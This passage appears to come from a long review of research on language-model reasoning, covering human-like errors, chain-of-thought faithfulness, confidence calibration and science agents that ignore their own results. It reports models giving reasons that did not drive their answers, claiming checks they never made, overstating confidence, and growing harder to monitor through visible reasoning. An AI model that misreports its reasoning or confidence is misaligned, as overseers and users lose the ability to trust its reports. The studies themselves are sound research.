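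This comes closer to surprise at one's own output than the "strawberry" or seahorse cases do, because the model's response depends on a mismatch between a word and the internal state that preceded it. Two studies tested a related ability by planting concepts in open models' internal activity and checking whether the models noticed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected planted concepts at moderate rates, never reported one when there was none, and gained this ability from post-training. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models could often tell that something was wrong but couldn't reliably identify the concept, and sometimes named the wrong one.

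A general signal that something is off, but not what, could plausibly lead to the unfocused rechecking seen in long chains of thought. But in all three studies, the researchers created the mismatch themselves by planting a word or a concept. A direct test would be to look for the same signal when a model counts three r's after guessing two, then block it and see whether the recounting stops.

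## How far the errors resemble human ones

Someone who guesses that "strawberry" has two r's and then counts three will probably count again, much as a reasoning model does. But a model could be called "human-like" because it fails the same questions as people, gives the same wrong answers, slows down on the same questions, or goes wrong through the same process. These standards go from weak to strong, and a model can meet one without meeting the next.

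### Four tests of likeness

Failing the same questions is a weak test because even unrelated systems share some failures by chance. Suppose that people usually fail 30 of 100 questions and a model fails 40. If the failures have nothing to do with each other, about 12 questions will defeat both and about 42 will defeat neither, so the two will agree on 54. A standard correction for this is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

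where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both succeed or both fail, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If 20 questions actually defeated both, they would agree on 70, and $\kappa$ would be (0.70 − 0.54)/0.46, or about 0.35. Chance agreement gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

A model fails in the same direction as people when it gives the same wrong answer. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* includes a question about a growing colony. The right answer is 59 days, but people are tempted to halve the total time and say 30. Early and small models usually got such questions wrong too, but with replies like "a lot" rather than the mistake people tend to make.

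To test whether models slow down as people do, researchers compare people's response times with the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought. Showing that the process is the same is much harder because it requires evidence about causes, such as finding that a change that reduces the error in people also reduces it in models.

Some of the failures described in earlier sections don't resemble human errors even by the weaker tests. Models looked for tricks in altered riddles, while people more often took genuine riddles literally. Most models also chose to walk to the car wash, but most people in a large poll chose to drive.

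### When thinking makes people worse

Deliberation usually helps people, especially when a question has a tempting wrong answer. Recognising a face is a well-known exception. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had listed US states and their capitals. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing.

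Later estimates are smaller. A review of earlier studies put the effect at about 12 points, and that may be too high, because small studies with positive results seem to have been more likely to be published. Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin (2014) and dozens of colleagues repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, as reported in *Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report*. They used the original 44-second video and a line-up of eight faces. People who described the robber straight after the video, and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword, did 4 points worse than the control group. The protocol had accidentally reversed those two steps, so 22 of the laboratories ran the study again with the crossword first, and the difference was 16 points.

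Describing a face may not damage the memory itself. The robber was in every line-up, so people would also have scored lower if they had only become more cautious and answered "not present" more often. Protzko describes checking this by leaving out everyone who gave that answer and seeing whether the others still chose a wrong face more often. In a later experiment with younger and older adults, the results fitted greater caution better than a reduced ability to tell faces apart.

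Giving reasons can also lead to worse choices. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 among students who only rated the jams, but 0.11 among those who first listed reasons for their likes and dislikes. Ap Dijksterhuis reported a related effect in 2004. Participants read 48 statements about four apartments, each shown for four seconds, and chose better after a distracting task than after deliberating. In 2015, however, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no advantage for distraction in a test of 399 people, and after reviewing earlier research they attributed the positive results to small studies.

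People can also perform a practised skill worse when they pay attention to how they do it. In 2002, Sian Beilock and colleagues found that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they paid attention to their swing than when they listened for a particular tone. Experienced footballers dribbling with their stronger foot also did worse when they concentrated on their feet, whereas novices did better. The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic, and attention breaks it up into separate steps again.

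In all these cases, thinking interferes with something people can do fairly well without putting it into words. Counting the letters in "strawberry" again is different, because the person is checking a result that was already correct.

### Giving models the tasks that trip people up

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chain of thought makes models do worse on tasks where verbal thinking makes people do worse. They compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning on six kinds of task from the psychology literature. Most of the models reasoned step by step only when told to. The table gives the results for one of these, GPT-4o, and the pattern across all the models.

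| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, chain of thought | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings from an artificial grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | Worse in 7 of 8 |
| Matching a face | 64.0% | 51.2% | Worse in all 6 |
| Learning labels with exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds | Slower in all 3 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2% | 93.9% | Mixed |
| Judging water levels in tilted glasses | 38% | 40% | No reliable change |
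| Choosing the best apartment, clearest cases | 80% | 87% | Mostly better |

In the grammar task, hidden rules generated strings of letters. The model received 15 valid strings and had to judge whether a new one followed the rules. Invalid strings differed from valid ones by one letter. People can often learn to make such judgements without being able to state the rules, and some studies, though not all, have found that they do worse when told to look for rules. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 23 points when it reasoned, and Claude 3 Opus's fell by 8.

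The paper's largest drop, 36.3 points, is less informative because it compares two different models. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when answering directly, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 57.7%. The researchers couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning, so they had no direct answers from it to compare.

The task with exceptions shows more clearly how reasoning went wrong. The model had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories, with feedback after each guess, until it got the whole list right or had gone through it 15 times. One feature predicted the category for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle. When GPT-4o answered directly, it reached a perfect score in its second or third round. With a chain of thought, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the number the general rule gets right. When the researchers explicitly told it to match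 licence plates, the disadvantage disappeared. People who have to explain their answers also tend to look for a general rule and learn the exceptions more slowly.

The three tasks where models did not consistently get worse help explain the three where they did. In the original study of logical inconsistency, participants had no training in logic, and explaining how two contradictory statements could both be true made them worse at noticing the contradiction. Models' training data includes a great deal of logic, and GPT-4o improved by 40 points when it reasoned. But Claude 3 Opus got worse on all three sets of logic problems, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best at answering directly, got worse on two of them. In the tilted-glass task, people do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. A model has probably never learned to imagine tilting a glass, so reasoning in words has no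 such intuition to disrupt.

Memory limits matter most in the apartment task. People who see 48 statements for four seconds each can't remember them all, so they have to deliberate about the ones they do remember. The models received over six times as many statements, but every statement stayed in their input. Their reasoning was therefore mostly a matter of adding up good and bad features, and it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, mainly because it often failed to state an answer after reasoning.

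Liu and colleagues conclude that deliberation hurts models as it does people when both share a limitation, such as difficulty putting a pattern into words, but not when only people have it. This is plausible, but the apartment task supports it less than it seems to. If the human effect isn't real, as the later replication suggests, the models had no human effect to match. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that another version of the task, such as one for a model with limited memory, might have produced the human result.

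In face matching, models fail at the same kind of task as people, but probably through a different process. People describe a face they can no longer see, then rely on memory to identify it. The models had the original face and the five candidates in the same prompt, so the description could not have displaced a fading memory. Greater caution is also a less likely explanation for the models' errors, because they were asked to choose among the candidates.

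The human literature was still a useful guide to where reasoning may fail. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 100,000 random samples of 50 from an earlier collection of 378 comparisons between direct answers and chains of thought. No sample had as large an average loss from chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Results from later reasoning models

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, followed up the grammar result. If reasoning disrupts patterns that a model has absorbed from statistics, it might also weaken stereotypes absorbed in the same way. They gave models a shuffled list of words about careers and families, for example, and had them pair each word with a man's or a woman's name. The score for a stereotype is

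$$b = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two groups of words that the model paired as the stereotype predicts. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that pairs words at random scores about 0.

Across 15 stereotypes, turning thinking on lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which does not reason first. But thinking did not reliably change Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, nor did step-by-step prompting reliably change Llama 3.3's. The researchers then tested words such as "cause", which is neutral but tends to appear near bad things, and found no similar reduction. So reasoning doesn't weaken learned associations in general. The drop for stereotypes may come from safety training, which teaches some models to avoid stereotypes when they have a chance to detect them.

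*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses stories to compare models, including reasoning models, on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. One of its three tests, HiToM, includes nested questions about what one character thinks another believes.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (no long reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
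|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69.4% | 54.9% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 78.2% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 76.3% | 80.1% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning gave no consistent advantage. On HiToM, o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at the highest, though effort hardly affected its scores on the other two tests. Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that long deliberation harms social reasoning.

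R1 may have made many of its errors on HiToM simply because it ran out of room before reaching an answer. The researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever the setting allowed, and R1's errors cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. The limit would also explain why the smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. In any case, the study can't show a human-like weakness, because it didn't test whether deliberation harms people on the same questions.

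*BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, also gave mixed results. Extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intends, where the literal reading misleads. But it hurt on some questions about physical situations and the scope of a phrase, where the first answer was sometimes right. Deliberation also helps or harms people depending on the task, but this similarity is too general to show much about whether models make errors as people do.

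### Errors in the same direction

Researchers have found many human-like mistakes in language models, especially older ones. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. They find this difficult, but do better when the rule describes a realistic situation than when it is arbitrary. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports the same advantage in Chinchilla, the largest PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Two of the larger models also did better than chance on arbitrary rules, although even the slower and more accurate human participants did not.

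This resemblance to human errors can disappear as models develop. Early models failed to understand questions like the one about the colony and gave odd answers. Larger models began to give the intuitive wrong answer that people give, and these errors largely disappeared with ChatGPT.

However, a study of 38 models found a trend in the other direction. It used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people treat what they hear as raising a question and then accept the first thing that seems to answer it. Suppose someone learns that either Ann has the red key and the map, or Ben has the blue key and the torch, and then learns that Ann has the red key. Many people conclude that she has the map. According to the theory, they take the first statement as raising the question of which alternative is true, and the red key seems to answer it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because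 Ann could have the red key without the map while Ben has the blue key and the torch.

The researchers generated 383 problems with a program based on the theory, then checked whether each wrong answer was the fallacy the theory predicts. Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two responses is better, were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes were predicted fallacies (rank correlation 0.36). As a hypothetical example, a weaker and a stronger model might each get 200 problems wrong, but the weaker model would make 60 predicted fallacies and the stronger one 90.

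This is a better test of direction than accuracy alone, and models are unlikely to have memorised the problems because a program wrote them. The correlation of 0.36 is modest, though. It accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks, so many models depart from the trend. The comparison is also with a theory of human reasoning, so the result depends on how well that theory describes people.

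Sentences with nested clauses allow a comparison between models' answers and people's actual ones. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", one clause sits inside another, and each added level of nesting makes the sentence harder to follow. For *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 such sentences with one to six nested clauses. Half describe plausible events, and the rest have the same structure but describe implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter. A reader who follows only the grammar should do equally well on both.

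With thinking off, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% on the simplest sentences to between 24% and 52% on the most deeply nested. The models also relied more on plausibility as the sentences grew harder. At the deepest level of nesting, Claude correctly answered 80.9% of easy questions about who did what when the sentences were plausible and 43.0% when they were implausible. Plausibility hardly affected its accuracy on the medium and hard questions at that level.

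Turning thinking on raised accuracy from 43.0% to 91.9%, so most of these errors came from too little reasoning. But thinking sometimes lowered accuracy on simpler sentences. For implausible sentences with one nested clause, Claude's accuracy on medium questions fell from 95.0% to 82.5%, a drop of 15 questions out of 120. Some of these questions only asked how many people, animals or things the sentence mentioned. In one example, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 each reached the right number, four, and then reconsidered whether to include one of the four. The researchers ran the thinking models only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

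Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers on sentences with up to four nested clauses. On plausible sentences, the volunteers got 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% right as the nesting increased. Plausibility helped at two levels, made no difference at one and hurt at another. The researchers contrast this uneven pattern with the models' steady decline. But each human figure comes from only 18 answers, with three people answering six questions about a single sentence. The apparent recovery from 39% to 72% is a difference of six answers, and one unusually confusing sentence could account for it. There are too few human answers to show whether people and models make different mistakes here.

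### Slowing down on the same questions

The best evidence for a deeper similarity is a study in which problems that took people longer also led models to produce longer chains of thought. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types, including arithmetic, logic and puzzles with coloured grids. As the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* describes, they measured people's response times and counted the models' reasoning tokens, since a model's speed in seconds depends on its hardware. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and the grid puzzles took the most.

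For DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average correlation of 0.57 between response times and length within a type of problem, so response times account for about a third of the variation in length. Across types the correlation was 0.97, but that figure rests on only seven points, one for each type.

The correlation can't show whether a model overthinks. In their own study, Hu and Wang calculate it from logarithms:

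$$r = \text{Corr}(\log C, \log T)$$

where $C$ is the number of reasoning tokens and $T$ is the human response time. If a model wrote ten times as much on every problem, each $\log C$ would grow by the same amount and $r$ would stay exactly as it was. A model could therefore write pages about 2 + 2 and still match people perfectly, as long as it wrote even more about harder sums.

The MIT study drew several critical letters in the journal that published it. Ivan Vankov and colleagues reported that changing the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B barely affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that it wrote at length about trivial sums. They suspected that the length of the reasoning mostly reflects a learned habit of wordiness. Yueqing Hu argued that the reasoning text may help a model reach its answer without describing how it does so. Marin Dujmović compared people and models to a bird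 and a car, which can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda's group replied that the correlation is real, needs explaining, and doesn't depend on people and models using the same steps.

Hu and Wang later tested the correlation in GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of effort. It stayed almost the same at every level, which they take as evidence that training fixes how a model divides its effort between problems. But the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, particularly on arithmetic, so this was a poor test of whether more reasoning alters the correlation. Their other result is more persuasive because general wordiness wouldn't explain it. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more when arithmetic became harder in a specific way, such as when a sum required carrying or had three numbers instead of two.

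Sentences that mislead human readers give similar results. A reader of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" tends to take the deer as what the man was hunting, and has to reinterpret the sentence on reaching "ran". *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 wrote longer chains of thought about such sentences than about control sentences that don't mislead, much as people slow down on them. But R1 also wrote long, repetitive chains about the controls, which give people little trouble. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises the study's wider finding as a tendency to keep ruminating on formulations of a problem that R1 had already explored.

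People and models also differ in when they stop. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the MIT data to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using six open reasoning models. To keep difficulty from distorting the comparison, the analysis gives every problem its own baseline:

$$\log t = \beta c + \beta_m (c \times m) + \text{baselines for the problem and the solver}$$

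Here $t$ is the time or number of tokens, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $m$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. A positive $\beta$ means people spend longer on right answers than on wrong ones, and $\beta_m$ measures how much this difference changes for models.

On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. In the models, the failed attempts were longer. The estimate for $\beta_m$ was −0.66, so the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people. Some people seem to have given up early, while others kept working and still failed. The median number of changes to the grid was 16 in the quickest quarter of failed human attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

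The pattern was similar for intuitive reasoning but less clear for a third task, on relations between things, where each model made only five to eight mistakes. The analysis also includes only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so it compares different models on the same puzzle and can't show that a particular model writes more when it is about to fail. Even so, the result fits the tests with missing information, in which reasoning models kept writing about problems that nobody could solve, whereas a person who sees no way forward can decide the puzzle isn't worth more time.

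### Shared text and separate processes

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including its mistakes. If many people online give the same wrong answer to a puzzle, a model that predicts text well should sometimes repeat it. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence that a model thinks as people do. Suppose a model would share a given error with 90% probability if it used the human process, and 80% if it had only learned from human text. After seeing the error, someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of a shared process only to about 53%.

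Most text doesn't record how long its writer took to think, so a model can't simply have copied people's response times. It could have learned that hard problems have long written solutions. But Hu and Wang cite a study in which smaller models learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Their chains of thought looked similar, yet the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. Some of the correlation therefore seems to come from learning to solve problems, not only from imitating how solutions are written.

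People and models could slow down on the same sums without sharing a process, because adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two for almost any system that works in steps. Right answers are equally ambiguous evidence of a shared process. *Wrong for the Right Reason?* describes tests on everyday situations in which models sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason. Models also sometimes made serious mistakes by misjudging the kind of situation, often as people do.

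Changing a possible cause of the errors can reveal more about why they occur than finding that models and people have similar scores. In the study of predicted fallacies, reversing the order of the premises made many models commit fewer of them, and premise order affects people too. This result is closer to evidence of a shared process, because the theory attributes the fallacy to the question raised by the first premise. But a language model also processes text from beginning to end, so order could affect it for different reasons than it affects people.

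Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) studied a possible cause of step-by-step thinking. They gave people and models word analogies in which words with similar meanings got in the way of the right answer. This interference hurt both people's and models' performance, and led people to reason step by step. The researchers leave open whether people and models benefit from thinking step by step for the same reason.

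## What these failures say about trusting a model's reasoning

A user can't judge whether to believe a model's next answer just from knowing that it makes some of the same mistakes as people. Even a user who believes the answer may have grounds to doubt the model's reasons for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a university mathematics competition, which asks for which positive whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, correctly answered that only $n = 1$ works. But for larger $n$ it tried a single example, which failed, and then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" that appears nowhere in its reasoning.

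Users may also want to know how well a model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. When an answer is wrong, a stated confidence of 55% at least warns the user, which makes the mistake easier to catch than if the stated confidence were 99%.

### The argument from silly mistakes

Mistakes like the ones about mammoths and car washes invite a sceptical argument:

1. A system that fails a trivial question is not reasoning.
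2. Its success on hard questions must therefore come from recalling its training data.
3. Recall doesn't help with new questions, so nobody should trust the system on them.

People fail trivial questions too. In the Rapidata poll, 28.5% of respondents chose to walk to the car wash, and nobody would conclude that they can't reason. When asked how the car would get washed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always saw its mistake, as people usually do once someone points out such an error. This fits the idea that a memorised reflex can hide a real ability, though that idea doesn't explain every failure.

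A silly mistake shows that a model doesn't use its abilities reliably, which is a serious criticism even if the model can reason. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, says an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

Recall does explain some successes. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can run code and use other tools, on 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with its own dataset. Agents running on Claude models got 95% right with the data and 83% right without it. Zhang and Li then edited the datasets to remove or reverse the evidence for each answer. An agent got credit only if its original answer was right, it changed or qualified that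 answer when the evidence was removed, and it followed the evidence when it was reversed. By this standard, the Claude agents scored 41%. In one run, an agent named a gene as its answer after noticing that the gene was missing from the dataset.

Recalling a stored answer can't explain a proof that nobody had written before. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so people can accept its proofs without understanding how the model works.

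Kambhampati, who doubted DeepSeek's account of its model's learning, accepts that these systems achieve remarkable things. He suspects they do so by "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, in which a model combines pieces that resemble its training examples. He may be right, but this doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion, because if recall includes combining old pieces into a new proof, it does help with new questions.

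How a model reaches an answer matters more when the answer is hard to check. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, a Google system that predicts protein structures from statistical associations that nobody fully understands. Scientists use it because it seems to work. But Mitchell also wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where answers are harder to verify.

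The sceptical argument does show that how hard people find a question is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong. Someone who can prove a new theorem can nearly always work out that a car has to be at the car wash. Success on a hard question is therefore good evidence that a person will succeed on an easy one, but it is much weaker evidence for a model, as models' lower scores on the trivial versions of famous logic puzzles showed.

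### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether chains of thought are faithful by asking ordinary questions in both directions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. They generated 4,834 such pairs, told each model to think step by step, and collected ten answers to every question. The correct answer is "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so a model that answers "no" to both contradicts itself.

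In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places so far apart, and wrongly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. The order of the two places in the question seems to have influenced the answer, but the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

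The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model generally leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors went in the same direction as the lean. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
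| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning model) | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did best, but longer thinking didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure rate rose slightly when the researchers increased its thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens. It had often replied that it lacked the information to answer when the budget was small, but with the larger budget it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

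Reversing a question might also change the facts a model recalls, which would make its answers inconsistent even if its stated reasons were the real ones. In about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, the only inconsistency was in the facts, such as different release dates for the same film. But in 18%, the model cited the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which differences in recall can't explain.

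Low rates on this test don't prove that a model's reasoning is faithful. A model that answers both questions correctly never counts as unfaithful, whatever produced its answers, so the test becomes less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. In one task, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's judgement of another patient who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the gain from the explanation is

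$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, they would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. It was similar when the predictors read a model's chain of thought instead of the explanation it wrote for the user. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so a model's explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge.

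Some explanations were badly misleading. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors who read the explanation got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, with the explanation that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

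Parts of a chain of thought may also have little effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Those steps can still be correct. For example, if a model has already counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly twice, a third correct count wouldn't change its answer.

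A model's stated reasoning can be faithful when its answer is wrong and unfaithful when its answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across its models and datasets. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for rejecting an answer than for confirming one. A visible error in the reasoning is a good reason to doubt the answer, but reasoning that looks sound may leave out what determined the answer.

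Users can seldom look up how faithful a current model's reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of faithfulness but use different methods, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so users may also have less reasoning to read in future.

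### How well models judge their own uncertainty

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that compared people with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku. They answered trivia questions, predicted American football results and Academy Award winners, and guessed what simple drawings showed. Both people and models tended to predict higher scores than they got. Afterwards, people lowered their estimates, while the models' estimates tended to rise, if anything. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14 right.

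The paper itself, *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, reports more mixed results. Sonnet was underconfident beforehand in both experiments that included it. People were overconfident afterwards in three of the five experiments and underconfident in the other two. The researchers collected the data over two years, using successive versions of the chatbots, all of which are now old.

Newer models differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 came closer on the simpler version of the same test. It gave 97 answers with a confidence of at least 90%, and 95% of them were right. However, only 13 of its 20 answers with a confidence between 80% and 89% were right.

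The same model can also behave very differently on another task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models guess which of several answers a teenager had written. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged only 62%, but it was not reliably related to whether the guess was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 88% and was slightly higher when the guess was wrong. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points when it judged whether texts contained invented claims. A stated confidence of 90% therefore means little until someone has compared that model's confidence with its accuracy on similar questions.

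A model's confidence can still help rank its answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chances for each one. They removed 13 after an audit and asked it to resolve the other 87. Its estimate was higher for a conjecture it settled than for one it didn't in about 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

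### Long reasoning as a warning sign

Unusually long reasoning often accompanies a wrong answer. In *PiCSAR* (2025), wrong answers were two to three times as long as right ones, for example 15,761 tokens against 5,651 on problems from the 2025 AIME. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models and found that chains of thought were 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones across its four benchmarks.

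Question difficulty may explain much of this link, but length can serve as a warning whatever the cause. The bigger problem is that reasoning lengths for right and wrong answers overlap a lot, so length can't show whether a particular answer is wrong. In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its reasoning is unusually long for 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. Of the 28 answers with long reasoning, 43% are wrong, compared with 11% of the rest. Those 28 are worth checking, even though more than half are right.

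The link between length and error also appears in models without reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models and found the strongest link in one of these. On mathematics problems with open-ended answers, length was about as good a signal of error with thinking turned off as with it on.

A model's stated confidence may not reflect this warning. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models got a question wrong at every level of reasoning effort, they became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned more. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. A very confident answer after a long chain of thought therefore isn't a reliable sign that the extra reasoning worked.

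### Agents that ignore their own results

When a count conflicts with a model's first guess, the model may check a correct result repeatedly. Models can also underreact to a surprise. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes videos in which a YouTuber asked chatbots what happens when someone holds a pen horizontally with both hands and lets go of one end. The chatbots predicted that the free end would drop. He then showed them on live video that he could hold the pen level with one hand, and ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen rotate "exactly as expected".

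In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 25,000 runs by agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks, mostly from chemistry and materials science, included working out which ions were in a solution by running simulated tests. One of the two agent designs prompted the model to reason in writing between actions. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs (619, according to Science News). In 68% of them, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53%, it made a claim it never tested, and it revised a belief because a result contradicted it in only 26%.

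The 26% is a share of all labelled runs, some of which may not have produced a contradictory result. The labels also depend on what the agent wrote, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would seem to have ignored it. Agents ignored evidence more often in routine workflows (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), where ignoring it matters more. But 60% is still high, and giving agents part of a successful earlier run didn't help on the hypothesis-testing tasks unless that part contained nearly the whole solution.

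*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested newer models on a similar problem. Each model received data from heating a plate of unknown material and could design four more experiments. It then had to estimate three properties, such as how well the material conducts heat, and give a 95% confidence range for each. To interpret the data, it used a simulator that sometimes left out a physical effect, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the plate. The simulator's best fit could look almost perfect, but the remaining errors formed a pattern much larger than the measurement noise, a clue that the simulator was missing something.

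The next table shows how often the ranges contained the true value when the simulator lacked a physical effect.

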